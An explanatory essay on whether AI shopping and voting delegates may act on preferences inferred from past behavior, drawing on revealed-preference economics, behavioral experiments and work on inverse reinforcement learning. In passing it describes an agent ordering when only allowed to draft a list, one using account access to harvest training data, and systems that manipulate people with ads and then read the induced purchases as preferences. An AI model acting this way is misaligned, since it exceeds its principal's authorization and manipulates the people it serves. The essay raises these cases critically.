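# Can an AI delegate legitimately act on preferences it infers from behavior?

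## What an AI delegate does and what legitimacy requires

An AI delegate is a software agent that makes decisions affecting a person, in that person's name. It may buy groceries, book a flight, negotiate a price or cast a vote. The person it acts for is the principal, a term from the law of agency, which governs what one party may do for another. Principals seldom spell out everything they want, so a delegate has to fill gaps in its instructions. The most readily available evidence for doing so is the principal's past behavior, such as orders, bookings and votes. Calling the resulting act legitimate means that the delegate had a proper basis for the decision and permission to make it, not just that the decision turned out well.

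### Delegates in use in 2026

Grocery shopping is the most ordinary example, and several companies released assistants for it in 2026. In February Uber released a trial version of Cart Assistant, which builds a basket from a typed list or a photo together with the customer's past orders, according to Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026). In June the delivery company Gopuff released an assistant that predicts the customer's next order, described in PYMNTS's *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order* (2026). Instacart introduced an assistant called Clementine in September, which the trade publication Grocery Dive covered alongside a similar launch by its competitor Shipt. When a customer types "order my usuals", Clementine fills a cart from earlier orders, according to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026). Instacart calls this feature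 "Reorder on autopilot", though the customer still has to accept the list and pay.

Punjabi Jagran's *AI ਸ਼ਾਪਿੰਗ ਏਜੰਟਸ ਦੀ ਐਂਟਰੀ* (2026) describes shopping agents that place and pay for an order once the user has specified their needs and a spending limit. Agents also book travel and negotiate purchases, and researchers are testing agents that vote.

How much of this people want is less clear. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. For each of nine everyday tasks, drawn from a pool of 45, respondents said how much an AI system should do if it could do the whole task. They answered "the entire amount" in 15% of the ratings and "none" in 16%. They chose full delegation more often for travel (21%) and messages (25%), and less often for emotional support (10%).

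Wheeler and colleagues read the respondents' written comments as a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the software does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence for that reading is weaker than it sounds, because only 8.8% of the usable comments explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, while 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. But the respondents were not watching an agent spend real money, and they did not waive approval by leaving it out of their comments.

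### The grocery case

Suppose Ruth has bought her groceries through the same app for two years. Her orders nearly always include coffee, oat milk, spinach and a packet of chocolate biscuits. She switches on an agent that reorders what she usually buys, and tells it to order every Thursday and spend no more than $120. Ruth is the principal and the agent is her AI delegate. Unlike Clementine, it checks out and pays without waiting for Ruth.

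If Ruth has typed "nothing with nuts", that is a stated preference, meaning one the principal has put into words, for example in a written instruction. Clementine has a "preference center" for entries of this kind. An inferred preference is one based on past behavior. Ruth never said that she likes the biscuits, but the agent concludes that she does because they appear in so many of her orders.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) separates the two kinds of information in an experiment. Participants chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a description of how they like to choose. One AI agent received a participant's past choices, another received the written description, and each participant chose which of the two to hand over. The experimenters scored the agents against further choices by the same participants. A natural score is the match rate, the share of a person's later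 choices that an AI delegate predicts correctly. An agent that predicts ten of thirteen choices correctly has a match rate of 77%.

A principal endorses a preference when, on reflection, they approve of being guided by it. Ruth can like biscuits and buy them every week without endorsing that preference, if she wishes it didn't guide her shopping. Authority is the permission from the principal that makes the delegate's act count as the principal's own. Ruth has bought the groceries her agent orders within the terms she set, but it is open to dispute whether she has bought anything it orders outside them, even though her account paid.

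### Prediction, endorsement, authorization

Ruth could ask of any item in Thursday's delivery whether the agent correctly predicted what she would have chosen, whether she endorses the preference it attributed to her, and whether she authorized it to act on that preference. Any one answer can be no while the other two are yes.

The agent's prediction can be wrong. Ruth spends a week at her sister's, and the agent, with no sign of the trip in its record, orders oat milk as usual. Ruth set up the standing order and is happy for her liking for oat milk to guide her shopping, but she wouldn't have bought any that week, and it goes off in the fridge. A wrong prediction can also be welcome. If the agent orders spinach in a week when Ruth would have skipped it, she may be pleased, because she means to eat spinach. The order still lowers the agent's match rate, which measures how closely its choices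 resemble the principal's. That resemblance is worth having only to the extent that the principal's choices are a good guide.

With the biscuits, only endorsement is missing. Ruth would have bought them this Thursday, as she does most Thursdays, and her standing order covers whatever she usually buys. But if she considered the question calmly, she would rather the agent left them out. The agent has found a real pattern in her behavior, but it has also changed her situation, because a lapse she used to repeat each week now happens automatically unless she notices and cancels it.

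Purchase figures do not show how common this is. Instacart reports that orders placed with Clementine contain more items than its typical basket and cost more than the $115 average. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* suggests that customers find it easy to pay for everything on the list, and advises them to check the suggestions first. It may equally be that people with a large shop to do are more likely to use an assistant, or that customers were glad to be reminded of the extra items. Larger orders are consistent with all three explanations, and only customers' own views of the extra items could show which is right.

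An agent can lack authorization even when everything else goes well. If Ruth had allowed the agent only to draw up a list and it had placed the order anyway, she would not have bought the items, even if she would have picked every one and approved of them all. The same would be true if a neighbor took her card from the drawer and did her shopping perfectly. Ruth might forgive the neighbor and even be grateful, but the neighbor would still have wronged her.

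Recent writing on agents that log in to other people's accounts supports treating permission as a separate question from prediction. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that a delegation is valid only while the account holder continues to authorize it, and that permission for one task must not become general permission to act inside the account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) is more permissive, arguing that users who may use a service should normally be free to send an agent in their place. But it also holds that an agent would exceed its authorization and wrong the user if it used its access to collect training data for the company behind the model. Both works limit a delegate's authority to what the principal granted, and accurately predicting what the principal would like does not extend it.

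Permitting an agent to act on inferred preferences does not obviously amount to endorsing those preferences. When Ruth switched on "reorder my usuals", she gave permission in advance and in general terms, and she may have had no idea what pattern the agent would find. Similarly, people who let a friend use their kitchen freely have not thereby approved every meal the friend cooks. Permission also still matters when the principal seems certain to have said yes, because that is a prediction and can be wrong. Relying on it also lets the delegate decide whether it has permission, which defeats much of the point of requiring it to ask.

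A builder therefore needs separate evidence for each question. Ruth's later choices test the prediction. Her considered reaction tests whether she endorses the inferred preference, provided that she can see what the agent inferred. Authority depends on something she did, such as setting up a standing order with a spending limit. A company that collects only purchase data has a good deal of evidence about prediction but at best hints about endorsement, from the items that customers cancel or return.

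### Revealed preference

The belief that a record of choices is enough draws on a respected method in economics called revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose, without asking them. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer behavior "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes. Utility here means an inner quantity of satisfaction that no one can observe, whereas anyone can observe prices and purchases.

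The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes how to infer a shopper's preferences from what she buys. An observer first uses the prices and the amount she spent to work out which baskets she could have afforded. If she bought basket *x* at prices *p*, then *x* is revealed to be at least as good for her as every basket *y* that would have cost no more (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*).

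Suppose coffee costs $4 a packet and tea $2, and Ruth pays $10 for two packets of coffee and one of tea. She could have bought one coffee and two teas for $8, so her choice reveals a preference for the basket with more coffee. Then the prices swap, and she pays $10 for one coffee and two teas, although the basket with more coffee now costs $8. Together, her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so no single ranking fits them.

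The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such reversals. If a person chooses *x* when *y* is available, they must never choose *y* and not *x* when both are available. If an observer has seen the person's choices from every set of two or three options, this axiom is enough to construct a consistent ranking. Real records are less complete, so economists rely on a strong axiom that also rules out longer loops, such as choosing coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee.

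These axioms make sense only if the person's preferences stay the same from one observation to the next and don't depend on the frame. A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as wording or time of day, that changes choices without changing the options. The observer also has to know what the options were. If the shop had run out of dairy milk, the observer learns very little from a carton of oat milk in the basket. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, write that neoclassical economics standardly assumes stable, context-independent preferences and judges whether people are better off mainly by whether those preferences are satisfied.

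If the assumptions hold, inference from behavior seems sufficient. Bernheim points out that when choices are consistent, saying that someone prefers *x* to *y* is equivalent to observing that the person takes *x* when offered the pair, and judging the person's welfare requires no further theory of what lies behind the choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, trace the standard approach to a deference to freedom of choice, the view that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. A delegate with a perfect match rate would meet this standard.

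Ruth's endorsement then adds nothing, since her choice already settles what is good for her. Authority is left out for a different reason, which is that economists usually address their advice to a planner, an imaginary benevolent official, and assume that the planner may act. Infante and colleagues discuss one such planner, a cafeteria director who decides which dishes to display most prominently and acts on her own authority and responsibility. A grocery agent, by contrast, has only the authority Ruth gave it.

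The assumption about frames is the weakest. In one field experiment, office workers picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week when they chose late in the afternoon. Many behavioral economists respond with preference purification, which means reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and treating that as the true preference. An agent that worked this way might treat Ruth's biscuits as a late-evening mistake and order what she would order with a clear head. That could well be an improvement, but it would be another inference about Ruth, further removed from her behavior, and she has neither seen nor approved it.

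### Liquid democracy

So far, Ruth has dealt with a single agent. But that agent might delegate part of the job to another, for example by letting the supermarket's agent choose substitutes, and the same underlying model might be shopping for a million other households. The best-studied formal model of how authority accumulates as people pass it on comes from voting.

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person may vote directly or hand their vote to someone else, who may hand it on. Suppose four neighbors, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, have to decide whether to build a playground. Ana hands her vote to Ben, who hands both their votes to Chloe. Chloe votes yes and Dev votes no. The path from Ana through Ben to Chloe is a delegation chain, the sequence of handovers between the principal and whoever finally acts. Chloe is a proxy, a voter who casts votes that others have handed over.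 Her weight, the number of votes she casts including her own, is three, so the playground wins by three to one. Ana can take her vote back at any time. If she does, and votes no, the result is a tie.

Ana picked Ben and may never have heard of Chloe. Chloe can now settle the question alone, although she started with one vote like everybody else. Both things can happen with AI delegates, so results about liquid democracy are useful for judging them. The comparison is imperfect because votes are identical and easy to count, while one AI model's influence over a million shopping baskets is neither uniform nor easy to measure. Voters in the basic model of liquid democracy also delegate their votes deliberately, so nobody has to guess whom they would trust.

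Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, sketched a form of transferable voting power in 1884, and Germany's Pirate Party later used liquid democracy software in its internal decisions. Google tried a version among its staff to choose meals. The researchers who ran that trial recommended that future systems suggest proxies to voters based on their earlier choices.

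## Reading preferences from a record of choices

An agent that reorders groceries and a system that suggests proxies both treat a person's earlier choices as evidence of what they want. If those choices are consistent, an observer can turn them into a ranking. But people often choose differently when only the frame has changed. Three examples recur in the debate about what such choices reveal.

### Mugs, snacks and gambles

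Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, randomly divided 77 students into three groups. They gave each student in one group a coffee mug, then asked whether the student would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Students in another group chose between a mug and cash at each of those amounts. The rest said whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median value placed on the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. When the experiment was repeated with 117 students at another university, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

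Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since each would leave with either a mug or money, but the sellers already owned the mug. The students also seem to have understood how to trade. In four related experiments, they traded tokens to which the experimenters had assigned a cash value, and they made 91% of the trades that standard theory predicts. With goods such as mugs and pens, they made an average of 31% of the predicted trades, and this did not improve with practice.

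Hunger affects food orders in a similar way. The late-afternoon snack orders mentioned earlier come from an experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). The researchers offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who chose a week ahead from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers varied the delivery time separately to isolate the effect of hunger at the moment of ordering. That hunger would have come and gone several times before the snacks arrived. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again, and people took far more unhealthy snacks than they had ordered. Unlike the mug experiment, which compared different people, this one found conflicting choices by the same people.

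The Allais gambles involve a less obvious inconsistency. The first choice is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $500,000. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the gamble on $2.5 million.

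Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not allow this combination. It values a gamble by multiplying the utility *u* of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Taking the certain $500,000 therefore implies:

*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5m) + 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*($500,000) from both sides and adding 0.89 *u*($0) gives:

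0.11 *u*($500,000) + 0.89 *u*($0) > 0.10 *u*($2.5m) + 0.90 *u*($0)

So the person should also prefer the 11% chance of $500,000. The two situations differ only in the 89% of cases that the choice doesn't affect, where the person gets $500,000 in one situation and nothing in the other.

Infante and colleagues discuss all three examples and point out that finding an inconsistency does not show which choice was right. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that does not settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Likewise, people must change one of their two Allais choices to satisfy expected utility theory, but the theory does not determine which one.

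### Using a record that contains conflicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use such records without deciding which choice was right. They describe a decision as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is the frame. *C*(*X*, *d*) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, and *G* for the collection of situations that count as evidence about the person's welfare. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y* if, for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*,

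*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*).

In words, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any frame that counts.

The definition needs one more condition to work on real purchase logs. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the observer knows what the person would choose from any small set of options, but Ruth's app has only a record of what she bought. If she has never bought rye crackers or rice cakes, she has never chosen either when the other was available, so each would rank above the other under the definition. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, therefore also require that the person has chosen *x* at least once when *y* was available.

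An observer also has to separate the options from the frame. If every detail of a purchase belonged to the option, "oat milk ordered at 9 p.m. on a rainy Thursday" would be available only once, and past choices couldn't be used to predict later ones. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. Oat milk tastes the same whoever orders it, so its taste belongs to the option. Ruth's tiredness while ordering plays no part if her agent orders for her, so it belongs to the frame. Hunger can belong to either. Her hunger when she eats a snack affects what the snack is worth to her, so it belongs to the option, but her hunger when she orders the snack a week ahead belongs to the frame.

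Suppose Ruth behaves like the median chooser when someone offers her a mug or cash, and like the median seller when she already owns the mug. For three sums of money, her choices look like this:

| Sum of money | Ruth is offered the mug or the cash | Ruth owns the mug and can sell it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug ranks above $2 |
| $5 | Takes the cash | Keeps the mug | No ranking |
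| $9 | Takes the cash | Sells the mug | $9 ranks above the mug |

The same holds for any other price. Below $3.12 she always ends up with the mug, above $7.12 she always ends up with the money, and in between, which one she gets depends on the frame.

The lack of a ranking at $5 does not mean that Ruth is indifferent. If she were, an extra 50 cents would make her prefer the cash whether or not she owned the mug. But at $5.50 she still keeps a mug she owns and still takes the cash when offered a choice between the two. An agent that averaged her two values would price the mug at $5.12 and confidently sell it for $5.50, although she did not value it at $5.12 in either frame.

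The rule ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling any choice in *G*. It leaves the mug and $5 unranked, because ranking the mug higher would overrule Ruth's decision to take the cash, and ranking $5 higher would overrule her refusal to sell. If the observer knows what she would choose from every small set, the rule also never produces a loop. Suppose it ranked coffee above tea, tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee. If Ruth were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked drink would always be available. This contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

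The rule can also keep an agent from inferring too much when a shopper buys nothing. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, loosely based on a real experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but buys no jam when there are thirty. Since the shopper has chosen jam over nothing and nothing over jam, the rule ranks neither above the other. An agent that saw only the choice among thirty flavors would wrongly conclude that the shopper doesn't want jam.

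Even a rule this cautious can give an agent useful guidance. Bouacida and Martin applied it to ten years of scanned grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Every shopper's choices formed a loop at some point, so no single ranking fitted any of them, but the rule still narrowed the average set of options to 1.31. They also applied it to an experiment in which students chose between payment plans, where it left an average of 1.32 options for the students who chose inconsistently.

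That is encouraging for grocery agents, with two qualifications. Because the shoppers had not chosen from every possible set, the guarantee against loops no longer applied, and the rule produced a loop for 19% of them. Also, a purchase record reveals a conflict only if the frame has varied. If Ruth had only been offered a choice between a mug and cash, her record would show a consistent value of $3.12, and the agent could not tell from it that she would refuse $5 for a mug she owned. To learn whether a preference holds when the frame changes, a builder may have to look for choices Ruth made elsewhere or change the frame deliberately.

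### Which frames count

Adding frames to *G* can only remove rankings or leave them unchanged. Suppose Ruth also behaves like the median buyer, who would pay at most $2.87. At $3 she ended up with the mug in both earlier frames, but as a buyer she keeps her money, so the mug no longer ranks above $3. (Buyers, unlike choosers, spend their own money, but the sums are small.) Bernheim and Rangel accept that if every conceivable situation counted, choices might be almost useless as a guide.

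Removing frames, by contrast, gives a clear answer, but the answer depends on which frames are removed. If only the choice between a mug and cash counts, Ruth values the mug at $3.12 and her agent should accept $5 for it. If only selling counts, she values it at $7.12 and the agent should refuse. Bernheim and Rangel leave the decision to the analyst, but they want the analyst to openly state and justify it. For a commercial agent, the analyst is the company that built it. A company that earns more when Ruth spends more has a reason to count her late-evening orders, and she would probably never learn that it had decided to do so.

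Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking Ruth which of her choices should count cannot resolve the conflict by itself. Her answer would be what they call a meta-choice, a choice between choices. She has to give it at a particular time and in response to particular wording, so it is another choice in another frame. If she decides on a Monday morning whether to trust her Monday plans or her Thursday cravings, she is as far from the cravings as she was when she made the plans. Giving her answer priority requires a reason, and if the reason is that she would choose to give it priority, that further choice needs a reason too.

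There is still reason to ask her. Her answer may deserve special weight because she is the principal and it is her life and her money, but not because of its place in a series of choices.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the more common choice, as a builder might prefer to do. There is no single correct way to count frames, since anyone can divide one frame into several. The person may also think most clearly in the unusual frame. If Ruth orders in a hurry every Thursday but sits down twice a year to plan what she wants to eat, counting orders would give the planning almost no influence.

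They are more willing to exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but this isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. If Ruth bought decaffeinated coffee because the two packets looked alike in the app, her agent can disregard that order, since she thought she was choosing something else. Evidence from outside the record, such as a complaint or a quick return, can show that she confused the packets. Preference purification also depends on judging whether a choice was a mistake when Ruth knew exactly what she was buying and was merely tired or tempted, which is much harder.

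### Why any values fit the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a complete record of choices would leave open what a person wants. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that software uses to infer a person's goals from observed behavior.

They give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. An agent with this knowledge would have a match rate of 100% and would learn nothing more from watching longer. The observer then tries to explain the policy with two components. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, based on how much the person wants it. A planner *p* turns those wants into behavior, and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The explanation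 fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. This planner is compatible with every reward function, so the person's behavior doesn't rule any of them out.

Very different explanations can fit Ruth's habit of buying chocolate biscuits on Thursdays. Perhaps she wants nothing and shops by rote, so that she would do the same whatever she wanted. Perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants precisely what she does, with a reward of 1 for buying the biscuits and 0 for anything else. Or perhaps she always does what she wants least, with a reward of −1 for buying the biscuits and 0 for anything else.

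Each of these explanations predicts every purchase Ruth will ever make, so no further purchase could count against any of them. But they have different implications for her agent. If she wants nothing, it does not matter what the agent orders. If she is rational, it should order the biscuits, and if she always defeats her own wishes, it should order anything but the biscuits.

An agent that treated every reward function as possible could not protect the person it acts for by being cautious. Regret here is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for every course of action, including doing nothing, some reward function makes the agent's regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

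### Why simplicity does not help

One objection is that these explanations of Ruth's habit are absurd and a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

By this measure the absurd explanations do extremely well. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces Ruth's behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behavior itself. Each absurd explanation adds only one line of code to that program, either "she does this whatever she wants" or "she wants exactly this".

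An explanation that people would find reasonable probably needs a longer program. Ruth might like the taste of the biscuits, prefer to eat fewer of them, and give in when she is tired. To predict her orders, the program would need to specify details such as how strongly tiredness affects her and whether it affects her more with biscuits than with crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but call it a conjecture. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest.

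Another result does not depend on the conjecture. If we start with whatever explanation of Ruth seems most reasonable, reverse all her wants, and make the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the two reversals cancel out and the behavior stays the same. The new program is barely longer than the old one, since it only flips two signs. So even if preferring simpler explanations ruled out the other absurd ones, it could not distinguish what Ruth wants from the opposite.

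Nobody will build a grocery agent on the theory that Ruth hates everything she buys. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge what others want and often agree, so it would be a mistake to treat preferences as unknowable. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which wants are likely. A builder who doesn't want to make such assumptions will make them anyway, most likely by adopting those built into a standard method.

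### Assumptions that restore inference

Revealed preference theory assumes that people choose what they most want. A popular, slightly weaker assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make random errors, with worse errors being less likely. This works well for random errors but fails when someone keeps making the same error, because an observer who expects errors to be random will treat the repetition as evidence of a strong want. Given Ruth's two years of biscuits, such an observer would conclude that she is very fond of them and content to be.

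An observer can instead assume a specific bias, such as giving any benefit that isn't immediate only half its weight. In Read and van Leeuwen's numerical example, a healthy snack yields 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one yields 100 at first and 100 later. If the snacks are available now, a person with this bias values the healthy one at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150, and so takes the unhealthy one. When choosing a week ahead, the person halves all the benefits, which makes the healthy snack worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100, and so orders the healthy one. With this assumption, a single set of values explains why people order an apple and then take a chocolate bar.

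The assumption also implies that the apple is better for the person, since its benefits add up to 225 rather than 200. But Bernheim and Rangel mention the opposite view, that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and think about it too abstractly from a distance. On that view, the person was mistaken when ordering the apple. The same two choices fit both accounts, and observing more choices of the same kind would not show which is right.

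Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which software infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also describe a 2019 conference submission, which they call a promising first try, in which the software starts by assuming that the person is close to noisily rational, then adjusts its model of the person's planning to fit systematic errors. These methods recover a good deal more than the older ones did, but they fill in the details of human error only after someone has decided roughly what it looks like, either by limiting which planners are possible or by assuming that the person is not far from rational.

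Knowing how a person reached a decision can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand, but Bob is playing as though his were even better. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to flatter him, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Someone who could see whether Alice was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which aim she had, if they interpreted what they saw correctly.

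A grocery app has weaker evidence of this kind. It may record whether Ruth searched for the biscuits or added them when they appeared at the checkout. The difference is suggestive, but concluding that she wants what she searches for more than what she picks up in passing requires a further assumption.

An agent can also distort the record it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. A pre-filled cart is a milder influence, though Bernheim and Rangel list a prominent default among their typical examples of a frame. After a year of automatic orders, most of the biscuits in Ruth's record will be ones her agent chose and she didn't remove. A builder should store those separately from the ones she added herself, or the agent will treat its own guesses as evidence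 of what she likes.

### When the agent misreads the options

The agent can make errors of its own. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI that ranks options but may misunderstand which ones are on the menu, so it might overlook some or recommend one that isn't there. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and receives one from a political science journal, because the AI interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does. The user sees only the recommendation, not how the AI interpreted the request.

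In Kops and Tsakas's model, the AI turns each menu *S* into an interpreted menu *I*(*S*) and recommends the option it ranks highest in *I*(*S*). Kops and Tsakas infer this ranking from the AI's recommendations, so that a user can check whether it matches the user's own. Their basic assumption is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the AI's interpretation of it. Suppose the AI recommends almond milk from a short menu and oat milk from a longer menu that includes everything on the short one. Almond milk must have been in the AI's interpretation of both menus, so the AI ranks oat milk higher.

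This method can leave large parts of the ranking unknown. Suppose Ruth prefers oat milk to almond milk and almond milk to soy milk. Her agent recommends oat milk when it is in stock and almond milk otherwise, which is what she would choose from any menu with two or three of these. But the agent has been misreading "soy" as "almond". It has never considered soy milk, so we can't tell from its recommendations where it ranks soy milk, which could be at the top. If the shop changes its labels and the agent begins to read them correctly, it may recommend soy milk instead. Kops and Tsakas conclude that an AI's recommendations can all match a user's preferences even when its underlying ranking does not.

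Kops and Tsakas prove that if an observer knows only that the agent always recommends something from the menu, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's ranking from its recommendations. The agent might interpret every menu as containing only the item it recommends, in which case any ranking would produce the same recommendations. This is the counterpart of the theory that Ruth shops by rote, but the error is in how the agent perceives the options rather than in how a person pursues her wants.

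The ranking becomes fully identifiable under the stronger assumption that one interpreted menu contains another only when the same is true of the original menus. Kops and Tsakas show that an agent meeting this condition at worst swaps labels consistently, for example by always reading "soy" as "almond" and "almond" as "soy", so it may still recommend things that are out of stock. An agent that always chooses from the menu and also meets their basic assumption reads every menu correctly, and its choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference.

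Kops and Tsakas have not tested any real agents, although they suggest that others use their results to do so. Their model shows that a good match rate on ordinary menus can hide a misreading. In the milk example, the misreading appears only when soy milk is the sole option and the agent still recommends almond milk. Builders should therefore test agents on very short menus, especially ones with items the agent has never recommended.

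### When to act without asking

These results support requiring an AI delegate to ask before it acts on an inferred preference, unless the inference holds in every relevant frame and under every reasonable assumption about how the principal makes mistakes.

Suppose Ruth buys oat milk in the morning and in the evening, whether she searches for it or sees it suggested, and whether she orders for the same day or the following week. Her agent could assume that she chooses rationally with some random error, that she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure, or that she appreciates things properly only when they are close at hand. All three assumptions favor ordering oat milk. Now suppose she also buys biscuits, except in the few orders she places several days ahead. The timing of the order then affects her choice, and the assumptions imply different answers about which choice was the mistake.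 Her agent should ask her about the biscuits, however accurately it can predict that she would buy them.

The constraint depends heavily on which assumptions count as "reasonable". If the theory that Ruth always does what she wants least counted, no inference would pass and the agent would have to ask about everything. The constraint would achieve nothing if only the builder's favorite assumption counted. A workable list would include the assumptions that informed people disagree about, such as whether plans or cravings are the better guide, and leave out those that nobody believes. No formula exists for drawing up this list. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to the Allais gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The builder should at least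 write the list down so that users and regulators can object to it.

The constraint is somewhat inconvenient for Ruth, because she has to answer questions that a bolder agent would have settled for her. Bouacida and Martin's figures suggest that conflicts between past choices alone would not make those questions overwhelming, though disagreements about error would add to them. Where a wrong guess would do little harm and Ruth could easily undo it, she may reasonably tell the agent to go ahead, but then it is acting on her instruction rather than on the strength of its inference.

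If Ruth has authorized the agent to sell her things, it can turn down an offer of $2 for her mug and accept one of $9. At $5 it should ask her, though she is likely to answer "Would you sell your mug for $5?" differently from "Would you rather have the mug or $5?"

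## Deciding which choices to treat as mistakes

Omar uses a delivery app to order dinner a day ahead. In the morning he nearly always picks a box of vegetables to cook, but after eleven at night he picks fried chicken and ice cream. Either way, the food arrives at seven the next evening, so his hunger when he orders doesn't predict his hunger when he eats. Omar now asks an AI delegate to order his dinners for the coming week, giving it a budget but no instructions about what to choose.

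The delegate can copy Omar's choices, correct some of them, or leave the matter open and ask him. Copying is less neutral than it looks, because software doesn't get hungry or tired and places orders at whatever hour its maker schedules. If it copies what Omar would order at that hour, what he eats depends on the maker's schedule. If it copies the overall proportions of his past orders, the result depends on how often he happened to open the app at night. Correcting his orders requires a reason to call some of them mistakes, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether such a reason exists.

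### Better off by their own judgment

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for correction in a 2003 paper and their 2008 book *Nudge*. They imagine a cafeteria director who knows that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. She can't simply give them what they would choose on their own, because their choice depends on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

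Since customers' choices don't reliably reveal that judgment, the director has to reconstruct it. Thaler and Sunstein base the reconstruction on the decisions people would make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This approach is called preference purification. A delegate using it would estimate what Omar would order if he were never distracted, misinformed or tempted.

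The words "as judged by themselves" are important to the argument. Infante and colleagues contrast the cafeteria director with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent overrules the child because she knows better, not because she thinks the child has made a mistake. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it. A planner who corrects people's mistakes claims to be less high-handed than the parent, by helping people get what they themselves think best. A company selling a delegate would prefer to describe its product that way too.

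The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives purification a firmer basis by explaining what a preference is. In his account, Jill prefers *x* to *y* if she ranks *x* higher after thinking about everything she considers relevant to how much she values them. A preference is therefore closer to a judgment than a feeling, and it can be wrong. If a cake's position on the counter doesn't affect its value, Jill can't consistently judge the cake better than fruit when it is at the front and worse when it is at the back.

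Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and as good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Where inattention, inertia, short-sightedness or addiction distorts them, he recommends purifying them before relying on them. He does not think that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even purified ones, because people can have false beliefs or knowingly sacrifice their own interests.

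He is more cautious about acting on the result. In a 2010 paper with Brynn Welch, he argued that policies which exploit people's psychological weaknesses reduce their control over their own evaluations, even when they benefit, whereas rational persuasion respects that control. Someone who shared this view could approve of a delegate that told Omar he would probably prefer vegetables on reflection, but object to one that ordered them without telling him.

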